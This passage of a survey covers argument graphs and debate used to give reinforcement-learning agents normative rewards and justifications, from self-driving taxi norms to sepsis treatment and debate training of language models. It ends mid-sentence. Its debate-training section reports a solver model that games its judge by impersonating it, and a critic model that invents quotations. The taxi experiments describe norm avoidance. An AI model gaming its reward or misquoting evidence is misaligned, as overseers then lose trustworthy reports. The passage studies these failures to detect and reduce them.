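An earlier version of the system, described in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), broke ties with a fixed ranking of values. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The law's argument favours alerting the police, while the parents' and manufacturer's arguments oppose it. When legality is ranked first, one way of comparing sets of values selects the alert, but another leaves the two outcomes tied. The 2023 version uses priority rules that depend on the circumstances, because stakeholders may not agree on any general ranking.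 Someone still has to write those rules, which Liao and colleagues take as given.

An extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor* gives two reasons for holding the debate at run time rather than having designers settle every foreseeable case before they release the device. Stakeholders can change during the device's lifetime, and a run-time debate keeps a record of who supported which decision.

Jiminy assesses actions before they happen, which is a drawback for a learning agent. Alcaraz objects that Jiminy can't learn from the actions' consequences, so it may approve an action that looks permissible but leads to an unavoidable violation several steps later. Jiminy also has to do all its reasoning while the device waits.

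### From a stopped taxi to a score of −1

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, keeps the stand-ins but uses them to judge the state that an action led to. They no longer have to work out what the agent should do, only whether it broke a norm. The norm is itself a node in the graph, and an argument that attacks it represents an exception. For each norm, the judge works in four steps:

1. It translates the state into facts.
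2. Each stand-in turns those facts into arguments.
3. The judge pools the arguments and attacks that bear on the norm and computes the grounded extension.
4. It returns −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

In the thesis's example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road at 16:23, during its working hours. Two norms are in force, a ban on speeding and a ban on stopping on the road. The table shows the other arguments the stand-ins build.

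| Fact | Argument | Stand-in | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vehicle is a taxi | taxi exception | taxi company | the ban on stopping |
| a car park within 40 metres has at least 10 free spaces | parking spot nearby | police | the taxi exception |
| there are very few cars on the road | no traffic | taxi company | the ban on speeding |
| the vehicle is in a city | no exceptions in cities | police | "no traffic" |

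Nothing attacks "parking spot nearby", so it enters the grounded extension first. It defeats the taxi exception, which reinstates the ban on stopping. The taxi is stopped on the road, so the judge returns −1. The ban on speeding also stands, because "no exceptions in cities" defeats "no traffic", but a stopped taxi isn't speeding, so the score for that norm is 0. The total for this state is −1.

An overseer can challenge this verdict in several ways. If the car park had only nine free spaces, the police argument would not arise, the taxi exception would stand and the score would be 0. She might think the police argument requires too many free spaces. She might also notice that the state records a customer's request to stop, but neither stand-in uses it in an argument.

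When two arguments attack each other, the grounded extension may leave the norm undecided. The judge then uses a ranking of the stakeholders to remove the attack from the lower-ranked side. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as not applying and returns 0. The agent therefore gets the same signal from an unresolved dispute as from a clear permission, although an overseer would want to know which had occurred.

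### Why violations and reward stay separate

A designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the task reward for each violation. Alcaraz advises against this because the agent will then break a norm whenever the reward is large enough. In his illustration, a customer is waiting beside the road, there is a parking spot nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h. A trained taxi has these estimates for its four possible actions:

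| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violation score |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

With a penalty of 30 for each violation, stopping would score 70 and driving at 50 km/h would score 60, so the taxi would stop. A penalty of 50 would prevent that, but it would fail if the reward for stopping were 120 and the other rewards stayed the same. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is no better, because a violation would raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation would have no further effect.

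Alcaraz instead adapts Emery Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent uses Q-learning to learn two estimates for every action in every state: Q_R, which predicts the task reward, and Q_V, which predicts the violation score. It then chooses an action by lexicographic selection, keeping the actions with the highest Q_V and taking the one among them with the highest Q_R. In the example, the first step leaves driving at 30 or 50 km/h, and the second selects 50 km/h. A higher task reward for stopping, however large, would not change this choice, because the first step rules out stopping before task rewards are compared.

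This strictness is a drawback when the graph is incomplete. If a passenger is badly injured and no stand-in has an argument about emergencies, the taxi will keep to the speed limit no matter how much the designer rewards a quick arrival.

Conflicts between norms are a harder problem. π-NoCCHIO runs a separate debate for each norm and leaves the learning agent to handle situations where it can't obey them all. In the basic version every violation counts equally, so if the agent must break one of two norms, the task reward determines which, and no argument in any graph explains the choice.

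Alcaraz suggests weighting the norms differently, or reporting violations of each norm separately and ranking the norms. A related framework, Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts, also treats each norm as a separate objective. According to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), it replaces a method that relied on punishments, which designers had to tune by trial and error. That method was unwieldy when norms conflicted, and designers had to retrain the agent when the norms changed.

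### How much risk to tolerate

Strict selection can also sacrifice a lot of reward to avoid a small risk. Alcaraz therefore proposes a tolerance, δ, which is the amount by which an action's Q_V may fall short of the best available. He illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

With δ = 0, selection is strict and the agent chooses a. With δ = 0.3, any action with a Q_V of at least −0.3 passes the first step. Actions a and c remain, and the agent chooses c because it has the higher reward. With δ = 1, all three actions pass and the agent chooses b.

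A small tolerance also avoids discarding good actions because of estimation error. Before learning has fully converged, two equally good actions may have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, and strict selection would discard the lower one.

However, δ is hard to interpret. A Q_V of −0.2 could mean a 20% chance of one violation or a 10% chance of two. The tolerance δ also applies to each decision rather than to a whole journey, so an agent that accepts an extra 0.2 expected violations at each of ten decisions adds two in all, even with a δ of 0.3. And because the agent measures δ from the best available action, a δ of 1 lets it accept three expected violations when the best action involves two. Neufeld's version uses a fixed threshold instead, which Alcaraz considers somewhat arbitrary. The same criticism applies to δ, since a designer has to choose it too.

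In four test scenarios, Alcaraz and Ceci used two settings, called reluctance and prudence, to shift an agent between utilitarian behaviour, which weighs outcomes, and deontological behaviour, which follows rules.

### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO with a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and wall tiles. At each step the taxi moves in one of four directions at one of two speeds. It loses 1 point for a slow step, 0.5 for a fast step and 10 for driving into a wall. It gains 100 points for delivering a passenger to a building, which ends the run. Otherwise the run ends after 60 steps. One passenger waits on the road. The other can be picked up at a parking spot, but the taxi loses 5 points for the time that passenger needs to get there.

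Three norms ban driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The pavement ban has no exceptions. A taxi may speed when it is running late, defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. A taxi may also stop on the road unless it is off duty or near a parking spot.

Alcaraz compared an agent that used strict selection with one that had a tolerance. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the agents chose at least 10% of their actions at random in order to explore. He then observed a separate run in which each agent followed its learned policy. He used four variants of the environment:

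| Variant | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | the basic version | 77 points, where the most possible without a violation is 79 |
| Taxi-B | no time cost before the pickup; picking up a passenger earns 50 points on the road and 45 at the parking spot | 140.5 points, the most possible, with no violations |
| Taxi-C | a 10% chance that the speeding ban applies despite an exception | the agents complied, including when the ban was forced on |
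| Taxi-D | a short cut across one pavement tile | the strict agent kept to the road; the agent with a tolerance of 1 took the short cut, earning more at the cost of one violation |

The agent falls two points short in Taxi-A because it tracks time only coarsely. It is off duty in the morning and can't tell when morning is about to end, so it takes a step back instead of picking up its passenger. In Taxi-B, the average reward fell early in training because the agent learned to avoid the passenger on the road before it discovered the other one. The trained agent also waited until evening to make its pickup so that it could legally drive fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and did not try to prevent it in these tests.

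These results show that scores of −1 and 0 from an argument graph can train a compliant policy on a small grid. They do not show that two separate estimates work better than a penalty, because Alcaraz did not train an agent with a penalty for comparison. The experiments also never used the ranking of stakeholders, because no two arguments in the test graphs attack each other and so the stakeholders were never deadlocked.

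The discount factor used in training could matter in harder environments. For tasks of limited length, Alcaraz recommends not discounting future violations, so that a distant but inevitable one keeps its full weight. Yet he lists a discount factor of 0.99 for both agents. At that rate, a violation that is certain to occur 60 steps later has only about 55% of its full weight, which gives an agent a reason to postpone violations it can't avoid.

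Larger graphs would slow training but not rule it out. Alcaraz measured an average of 6 milliseconds to compute the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. Doing this once per step for two million steps would take more than three hours.

### Overrides and accident reconstruction

The Taxi-C variant simulates a human operator who intervenes. π-NoCCHIO can add a label for each norm to the state that the agent receives. "On" means that the norm will apply in the next state whatever the stand-ins conclude, "off" that it will not apply, and "none" that the stand-ins will decide. During training, the system sets these labels at random and scores the agent accordingly. After training, an operator can change the taxi's behaviour by changing a label, without retraining the agent.

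An operator can't add a norm in this way, because the agent would have no training on it. More labels also give the agent more to learn, since three norms with three possible labels each produce 27 combinations for every situation on the road. Taxi-C tested only the "on" setting for the speeding ban. The "off" setting is riskier because an intruder could use it to disable a safety rule. Alcaraz proposes leaving the most sensitive norms without labels, so that nobody can override them.

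He also proposes removing the stand-ins after training. The deployed taxi acts on its learned estimates and no longer needs the arguments, which may contain confidential information such as a manufacturer's agreements with other companies. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the stand-ins and run them on the recorded state, which Alcaraz compares to a search that requires a warrant. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, consider it an advantage of Jiminy that stakeholders can scrutinize each other's norms. Removing the stand-ins protects trade secrets, but it also prevents overseers from disputing an argument until something has gone wrong.

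Suppose a cyclist collides with a taxi that has stopped on the road. If the taxi recorded its state, an investigator can rebuild the debate: the facts, the arguments, who supplied each argument, and the verdict that the ban on stopping applied because there was a parking spot nearby. She needs the version of the stand-ins that trained the taxi, since a later change to their rules could reverse the verdict.

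She can't tell from the debate alone why the taxi stopped. She also needs its Q_V and Q_R estimates for every available action, the tolerance, and the operator's labels. If Q_V for stopping was close to 0, training had failed to teach the taxi that this stop was a violation. If Q_V was −1 but every other action scored lower, the taxi chose the least bad option. A tolerance of 1 could have let it stop to gain the reward, or an operator may have switched the ban off. The reconstructed graph would look the same in all four cases, but different people would be responsible.

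### Reasons that govern the agent as it acts

The reason-based artificial moral agent (RBAMA) continues to use its reasons after training. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and any who fall into the water will drown unless the robot rescues them. One rule creates an obligation to rescue when someone is in the water, and another creates an obligation not to push people off when someone is on the bridge. If the robot can't meet both obligations, a priority order determines which one prevails.

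These are default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Dargasz combines them using a method from the philosopher John Horty. They serve a similar purpose to Dung's argument graphs, though they don't form a graph of that kind. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed a design in which the rules generate a shield, a filter that blocks any action that would breach an obligation. The shield can stop the robot from pushing people, but it can't make the robot carry out a rescue. Dargasz therefore adds a separate neural network trained for rescues, which takes over when an obligation to rescue someone arises.

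The robot learns its rules from a moral judge, such as a group of stakeholders, who corrects it case by case. If the robot goes past a drowning person without helping because it has no relevant rule, the judge points out the reason it missed, and the robot adds the rule. A rule-based program played the judge in the experiments, so the results do not show what rules people would teach.

For an overseer, the main advantage over π-NoCCHIO is that the reasons are part of the computation that constrains the action. If the robot turns back from the bridge because its shield blocked the crossing, the rule behind the shield faithfully explains why it turned back. The rule does not explain the details of a rescue, which come from the neural network.

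Dargasz's example shows that such an explanation can still fall short as a justification. A robot that ranks rescue above not pushing might push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and she considers this reasoning arguably sound. Many people would object that it puts a second person in danger. The overseer can identify the priority that led to the push and ask for it to be changed, but the system offers no further argument for that priority. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. The obligation to rescue arises whenever someone is in the water, whether or not the robot is likely to succeed.

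Alcaraz identifies another weakness of filters in an earlier design by Neufeld and colleagues. An agent that picks only from permitted actions may reach a situation where no action is permitted, and it has not been trained to choose the least harmful violation. Designers can reduce this risk by combining filtering with training signals. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) uses a supervisor that can block actions, punish violations during training, or do both, and adds a module on top of it to explain the agent's behaviour.

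A third option is to let the agent decide by other means and then express its reasons as arguments. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) does this for a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot has six possible actions, such as reminding the patient to take medication or notifying a human overseer. A decision tree scores how far each action satisfies or violates seven duties, and a learned principle compares the actions in pairs.

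Suppose the patient refuses medication. Warning the patient scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while doing nothing scores −1 and 0. The warning is 2 points better on harm prevention and 1 point worse on autonomy. If the principle is to choose an action that gains at least 2 points on harm prevention and loses no more than 1 on autonomy, the robot gives the warning. A program works out these limits from pairs of actions where ethicists agreed which action was better.

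The original robot could rank its actions but couldn't explain the ranking. Liao, Anderson and Anderson translate the scores and comparisons into a graph of arguments, so that the actions the graph justifies correspond to those the robot would choose. The explanation is post-hoc, but it draws on the scores and the principle that produced the choice, and an overseer can use it to find which duty was decisive. The explanation has less authority in situations unlike the original cases, because the robot then applies limits that fit the ethicists' earlier judgements, and perhaps no ethicist has considered whether those limits suit the new situation.

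## Can a reward be learned from debates or from human preferences?

AJAR and π-NoCCHIO need someone to write the arguments and attacks before training starts. This is manageable for a taxi with three norms, but a doctor in intensive care weighs dozens of measurements and could hardly list the reasons for every dose in advance. Two early projects tried to learn the reward from examples of which decision a person preferred. One had programs debate two possible actions, and the other treated whole stretches of behaviour as arguments.

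### A debate over two actions

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, begin with an agent that already performs its task well, and call its policy the baseline. They then train a second agent, the justifiable agent, to choose actions that are easier to defend than the baseline's. Once both have chosen an action for the same state, a debate determines the reward:

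1. Two debating programs, one for each action, take turns revealing a piece of evidence, which is one measurement from the state. Neither can repeat a measurement.
2. After a fixed number of turns, a learned judge gives each action a score. It sees only the measurements that the debaters revealed.
3. The justifiable agent gets a debate reward of 5 if its action has the higher score, −5 if it has the lower score, and 0 if the scores are equal.

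The reward used in training mixes this result with the ordinary task reward:

r = (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × debate reward.

The debate coefficient λ ranges from 0, where the agent learns only the task, to 1, where it learns only to win debates.

This reward makes sense only if each debate has a definite result under best play. Each debate has one because the number of turns is fixed, both debaters can see everything revealed so far, and one side's gain is the other's loss. We can find the result by working backwards. For every position just before the last turn, we find the measurement that is best for the debater about to speak. We then find the best choice one turn earlier, given that reply, and continue back to the opening. For example, suppose a debater can open with blood pressure or heart rate, and the opponent has a winning reply only to blood pressure. The debater wins by opening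 with heart rate.

In symbols, the value of the game is

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of G(σ₁, σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the debaters' strategies and G is the result for the first debater: 1, 0 or −1. There may be several best ways to play, but they all give the same value. The value can depend on who speaks last, though, and Sukovic and Radanovic pick the opening speaker at random.

Nobody computes this value exactly, because a debate with 44 measurements and six turns has more than five billion possible sequences. Sukovic and Radanovic instead train neural networks to debate and use the result as an estimate. The estimate is good only if both networks debate well.

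The judge is also a neural network. It learns from pairs of actions in which one is marked as preferred, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities of preference. If the judge gives actions a and b the scores J(a) and J(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

exp J(a) / (exp J(a) + exp J(b)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, predict that a person will prefer the first action 73% of the time.

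None of this produces an argument graph. A measurement such as a heart rate does not attack anything, and only the judge's learned weights connect it to a treatment. An overseer gets a short list of measurements and a verdict. She can check whether the measurements are right, but if she thinks the judge draws the wrong conclusion from them, she has no explicit link between arguments to dispute.

### The sepsis experiments

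Sukovic and Radanovic tested the method on hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. For each four-hour step, the records describe the patient by 44 features, such as age, temperature and blood pressure. At each step the agent chooses one of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each debate reveals six of the 44 features.

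To train the judge, they paired the treatment the clinician gave with another drawn at random and marked the clinician's as preferred. The table shows how often the judge picked the clinician's treatment on new cases.

| Source of the six features | Judge picks the clinician's treatment |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 65% |
| SHAP | about 70% |
| Trained debating programs | near 90% |
| Three from a program trained by debate, three from an opponent trained to mislead the judge | about 85% |
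| Three from a program trained alone, three from such an opponent | 38% |

The rise from 65% to nearly 90% is less impressive because the programs in that test selected evidence for the clinician's treatment, which was the answer counted as correct. A program trained without an opponent did about as well. The test shows that well-chosen evidence can move the judge towards a given answer, but evidence chosen to support a bad treatment might move it just as easily.

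The tests with a misleading opponent are more informative. When the opponent attacked the evidence chosen by the program trained alone, the judge preferred the wrong treatment more often than the right one. Training by debate prevented most of this damage. The program trained alone had to present all three of its features before its opponent responded, but this does not explain the gap, because it did even worse when the two took turns.

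SHAP is a method that gives each input to a model a share of the credit for the model's output. Sukovic and Radanovic took the six features with the largest shares in the treatment policy's decision and showed them to the judge. SHAP is meant to identify the features that influenced the policy, while the debaters had been trained with this judge to pick features that would convince it. The result of about 70% therefore does not mean that SHAP explained the policy badly. In the terms used earlier, SHAP is meant to produce an explanation and the debate a justification.

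The judge's training also did not match its task, because it learned from features drawn at random but then had to assess features that a debater had picked to win. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which describes a system that detects scam videos through debate, addresses a similar mismatch. It splits the training videos into two halves, trains a debater on each, and has each debater argue about the half it was not trained on. The judge therefore trains on arguments like those it will assess in use, made by debaters that have not already seen the videos.

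The main limit of the sepsis study is that its "human preferences" were synthetic, and no person judged a debate. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that the clinician was always right, so the data label the clinician's dose as better justified even if it was wrong and the patient died. The comparisons were also easier because the alternative treatment was drawn at random from the other 24 and would often be implausible. A real reviewer would more often have to choose between two neighbouring doses, and reviewers would disagree.

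### What the agent gives up to be justifiable

With a higher λ, the judge preferred the agent's treatments to the baseline's more often, but estimated patient outcomes were slightly worse. Even the agent trained only on debates remained competitive. The agent and the baseline chose the same treatment about 49% of the time at λ = 0.25 and about 35% at λ = 1.

The value of λ sets how much winning debates counts relative to keeping the patient alive. The task reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller intermediate rewards for signs such as organ failure. At λ = 0.25, the difference between survival and death is worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, and the difference between winning and losing a debate is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Leaving discounting aside, the agent therefore gains as much from winning nine debates it would have lost as from saving the patient. At λ = 0.5,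 it needs to win only three such debates to gain as much, and the average patient's record has 13 steps.

The harm may be small because the preferences reward an agent for treating patients as the clinicians did, and only slightly more than 6% of these patients died. If the reviewers' preferences conflicted with good outcomes, the same λ could cause much more harm.

Sukovic and Radanovic estimated outcomes from existing records rather than by treating patients on the agents' advice. They gave more weight to records in which the clinician acted as the agent would have. They also found that mortality was lowest where the clinician's doses were close to an agent's recommendations. This held for every agent, including the baseline, so it does not show that the agents trained on debates are better. The judge's preference for those agents is not independent evidence either, since the same judge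 supplied their reward.

Another comparison does support short debates. Sukovic and Radanovic replaced the debate with a judge trained on all 44 features. The resulting agents agreed with the clinicians about as often as those trained on debates over six features, and their estimated outcomes were similar, although the full-information judge gained an advantage as λ rose. If the result carries over to human judges, a reviewer could read six measurements instead of 44 and lose little.

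### Trajectories as arguments

Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, do use an argument graph, but its arguments are not reasons in the usual sense. Each is a trajectory, a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. Their aim is to get more training data out of each human answer, because people are slow and expensive to ask. The method works as follows:

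1. An agent moves at random and produces a set of trajectories.
2. Two trajectories attack each other if they are further apart than a threshold, δ, at any time step.
3. A person watches pairs of trajectories that attack each other and picks the better one of each pair.
4. A program finds the preferred extensions of the graph. Since all attacks are mutual, these are the groups of trajectories that all lie close to one another and to which no other trajectory can be added.
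5. The program ranks the groups by counting the person's preferences between their members. It then treats one trajectory as better than another if some group containing the first outranks every group containing the second.
6. It deletes each attack from a worse trajectory on a better one. Each remaining attack becomes a training label, and a neural network learns a reward that fits the labels, again using the Bradley–Terry formula.

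For example, A, B and C could be three trajectories in a maze, with δ = 0.2. A and B go up the same corridor and are never more than 0.05 apart. C turns right and ends more than 0.3 from both. A and B therefore each attack C, and C attacks both of them, so the preferred extensions are {A, B} and {C}. A person compares A with C and prefers A. {A, B} now has one preference over {C} and none against it, so the program infers that B is also better than C and deletes C's attacks on A and B. The attacks from A and B on C remain, so the program gets two labels from one human answer.

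The inference can also contradict the person's answers. Suppose there is another trajectory, D, that stays close to C, and the person prefers A to C but prefers D to both A and B. The group {C, D} now beats {A, B} by two preferences to one, so the program records that C is better than A, even though the person preferred A.

The maze experiments used 100 trajectories of 20 steps. With δ = 0.2, they produced 8,230 attacks, or 4,115 pairs, and the program derived a label for every pair from as few as 100 human answers. Ward and colleagues compared this with the standard method of training only on the pairs the person compared. The table shows how well each reward model predicted preferences that were not in its training data, and how far the agent ended from the goal after 15 minutes of training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

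| Source of the preferences | Training labels | Correct predictions | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human answers, standard method | 100 | 79.8% | 0.97 |
| 100 human answers, with argument graph | 4,115 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| 200 human answers, standard method | 200 | 89.6% | 0.93 |
| 200 human answers, with argument graph | 4,115 | 89.3% | 0.50 |
| Repeated rounds of questions, standard method | 131 | not measured | 0.76 |
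| Repeated rounds of questions, with argument graph | 773 | not measured | 0.97 |

With 100 answers, the graph improved both the predictions and the agent's behaviour, while the agent trained by the standard method learned only to move downwards. With 200 answers, the graph no longer improved the predictions, but the agent still ended closer to the goal. An agent trained on the true reward ended at a distance of 0.65. Distance is a rough measure, because the way through a maze may first lead away from the goal. Ward and colleagues also trained each agent only three times.

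In the repeated rounds, where the improved agent produced new trajectories to compare, the graph made the result worse. Ward and colleagues call this surprising.

### Does dissimilar mean conflicting?

The method assumes that dissimilar trajectories reflect a disagreement about what to do. If two agents go round opposite sides of an obstacle, their trajectories attack each other even if both reach the goal equally well. Two trajectories also attack each other if one agent follows the other's straight path but starts 11 steps later, because each step covers 0.02 and the later agent is therefore 0.22 behind.

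The assumption is weaker still in the experiments with human answers, because each trajectory began at a random place in the maze. If two agents start more than 0.2 apart and both head straight for the goal, their trajectories attack each other from the first step. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of trajectories, 4,115 were in conflict, and these attacks probably reflected where the agents were as much as what they did.

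Similar trajectories can also differ in quality. In the example, a thin wall might separate A from B and leave B in a dead end. The program would still give B the credit that A earned. The person would not catch the mistake by comparing A with B, because they see only pairs that attack each other.

The labels can still be useful when the assumption fails. To learn a reward for each place in the maze, the network needs evidence that some places are better than others, and comparisons between distant trajectories provide it. This may be why the method did well with random starting points. In the repeated rounds, all trajectories began at the same place, so the attacks depended only on behaviour, and the method failed. But those rounds also differed in the number of questions and the length of the trajectories, so the results do not show whether the starting points caused the failure.

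The graph is of little use to an overseer as a justification because it does not include the reasons for people's preferences. An attack means that two trajectories were far apart, and an accepted trajectory is one that people preferred or that resembles one they preferred.

### Debate as training for language models

Both studies were small, and research since then has mostly moved to language models. It has also exposed weaknesses in the Bradley–Terry formula that both studies used. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores for language models are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, that models learn to exploit the scores as training proceeds, and that the scores can reward irrelevant features such as length. The first problem arises because the formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Sukovic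 and Radanovic avoid this problem by considering only which of two scores is higher, but their agent could still learn to exploit the judge's errors.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018, and Sukovic and Radanovic built on their proposal. The method is meant to let a weak judge supervise a stronger system by having a second strong system point out the first one's mistakes. An early attempt to train language models this way did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. Other work uses debates as training examples. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) turns debates between a small model and stronger ones into trees of preferences and trains the small model on those trees.

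In the most direct test so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution and another copy criticized it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If it accepted the answer six times, for example, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

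Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. A model rewarded by an automatic check of its answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the one trained without a critic. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without an answer key nobody can see when accuracy peaks and training should stop.

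The critic was not honest, however. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. It also invented quotations from the solution when the judge was weakened. An overseer who read these debates as justifications would often be misled, even though the training improved the solver's answers. They also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critic. The solver learned to exploit this arrangement faster than the single-solution one, which suggests that methods relying on pairwise preferences may have the same weakness.

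*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic makes a judge's labels more accurate. The study tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, without training them. The critic helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish that a critic needs both conditions to help, but both are easy to test before training.

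It is less clear whether the critic itself needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on some tasks, but selecting stronger criticisms made no detectable difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. The results may differ because selection works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that the solver learns on one question and reuses on the next.

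All these results come from tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder for a judge to detect on questions of value, the questions AJAR's designers had in mind. Even on checkable tasks, Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* that incentives were misaligned in a debate game whose rewards they had carefully matched to the theory.

### A formal rule in place of the judge

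A solver can't persuade a judge that follows a fixed formula, but it can still exploit the scores that go into the formula. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write arguments for and against a claim. A second model gives each argument a base score, and a fixed formula called DF-QuAD uses these scores to compute the claim's final strength. A strength of at least 2/3 counts as "true", at most 1/3 as "false", and anything between as "uncertain".

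The model that writes the arguments receives a reward of 100 if the verdict matches the known answer. Otherwise, the reward decreases as the strength gets further from the right range. For example, if a true claim ends with a strength of 0.5, the reward is 200 × 0.5 ÷ (2/3) − 100 = 50. Unlike a debate judged by a model, this method requires claims whose answers are already known.

The reward raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.1%, on a balanced set of 750 claims. Training the model that assigns base scores raised it much more, to 67.7%. Combining the two gave 66.8%, slightly worse than trained scores alone. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the scoring model had not learned to assess the kind of arguments that the newly trained writer produced, the same kind of mismatch as in the sepsis study.

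A formal rule can also reward a model for reasoning correctly about arguments. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates argumentation problems, checks a language model's answers with a formal engine, and uses the result as the reward. One training run more than doubled the model's rate of complete solutions. But the model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. One type of problem required it to construct a preference between premises, and only 1 of 2,480 training attempts at this type earned a reward. The model solved none of the test problems of this type before or after training.

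## Can an argument graph be extracted from data or from a trained model?

People or language models wrote the arguments in most of the systems described so far. A program can also build a graph from examples or from a trained model. What an overseer can learn from the result depends on how the graph relates to the system that made the decision:

- If the system computes its decision from the graph, the accepted arguments explain the decision faithfully.
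- If a program learned the graph from the same data as the system, the accepted arguments may justify the decision, but the system may have reached it in another way.
- If the graph approximates a trained model, it explains the model's decisions only as far as the approximation holds, so someone has to measure how closely the two match.

### Learning which arguments should win

In *ORLA* (2023), Otero, Craandijk and Bex used an argument graph as the policy for three simulated footballers, called takers, who try to win the ball from four keepers. They started with 39 arguments that human experts had proposed, each with a condition and an action. One argument is that a taker should tackle if it is the closest to the ball, and another is that it should mark a certain keeper if it is the closest taker to that keeper. Two arguments attack each other if they assign different actions to one taker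 or the same action to two takers.

Because every attack is mutual, the grounded extension would leave most conflicts undecided. Otero and colleagues therefore rank the arguments, and an attack from a lower-ranked argument on a higher-ranked one fails, as in the value-based frameworks described earlier. Suppose a taker is closest both to the ball, which supports tackling, and to keeper 3, which supports marking that keeper. If tackling ranks higher, only its attack on marking succeeds, so the taker tackles.

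A learning program finds the ranking by trial and error. It generates an order for the 39 arguments, the takers play a match with it, and the program gets a higher reward the sooner the match ends. In a second version, all arguments of the same type share one rank, so there are only five ranks to read. The table shows the average match length in seconds, where shorter is better for the takers. All the learned policies were trained on the smaller field.

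| Takers' policy | 40 × 40 field | 60 × 60 field |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Experts' ranking of the arguments | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no arguments | 9.1 | 15.0 |
| Graph extracted from those trained takers | 12.2 | 20.0 |
| Learned ranking of 39 arguments | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| Learned ranking of five types | 8.7 | 13.3 |

In this game, acting on arguments reduced the takers' performance little or not at all, and takers that did so performed better on a larger field than takers trained without arguments. The policy that was shortest to read also performed best on the training field. Its learned ranking differs from the experts' mainly by putting marking the keeper at the narrowest angle slightly above marking the nearest keeper, whereas the experts gave the two equal weight.

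The extracted graph did much worse with the same 39 arguments. Its ranking came from imitating the actions of the takers trained without arguments. The graph chose the same action as one taker 99% of the time, but the rate was 97% for another and 41% for the third. An overseer who used the graph to explain the third taker would be explaining an action it didn't take more than half the time. Even the 99% figure measures only whether the actions match, so a taker could tackle for a different reason from the one in the graph.

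With a learned ranking, an overseer can see that a taker tackled because both conditions held and tackling ranked higher. No argument supports the ranking itself, which was selected because matches ended sooner with it. Also, the takers can act only on considerations that the experts included in their list.

### A neural network as a weighted graph

Some neural networks are already argument graphs, so no extraction is needed. A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and converts the total, z, into an output called its activation. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) showed that if the conversion uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the network is a weighted graph in which the arrows also carry weights. Each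 neuron is an argument, and its activation is the argument's strength. A connection with a positive weight is a support, and one with a negative weight is an attack.

For an argument with base score b, the strength is

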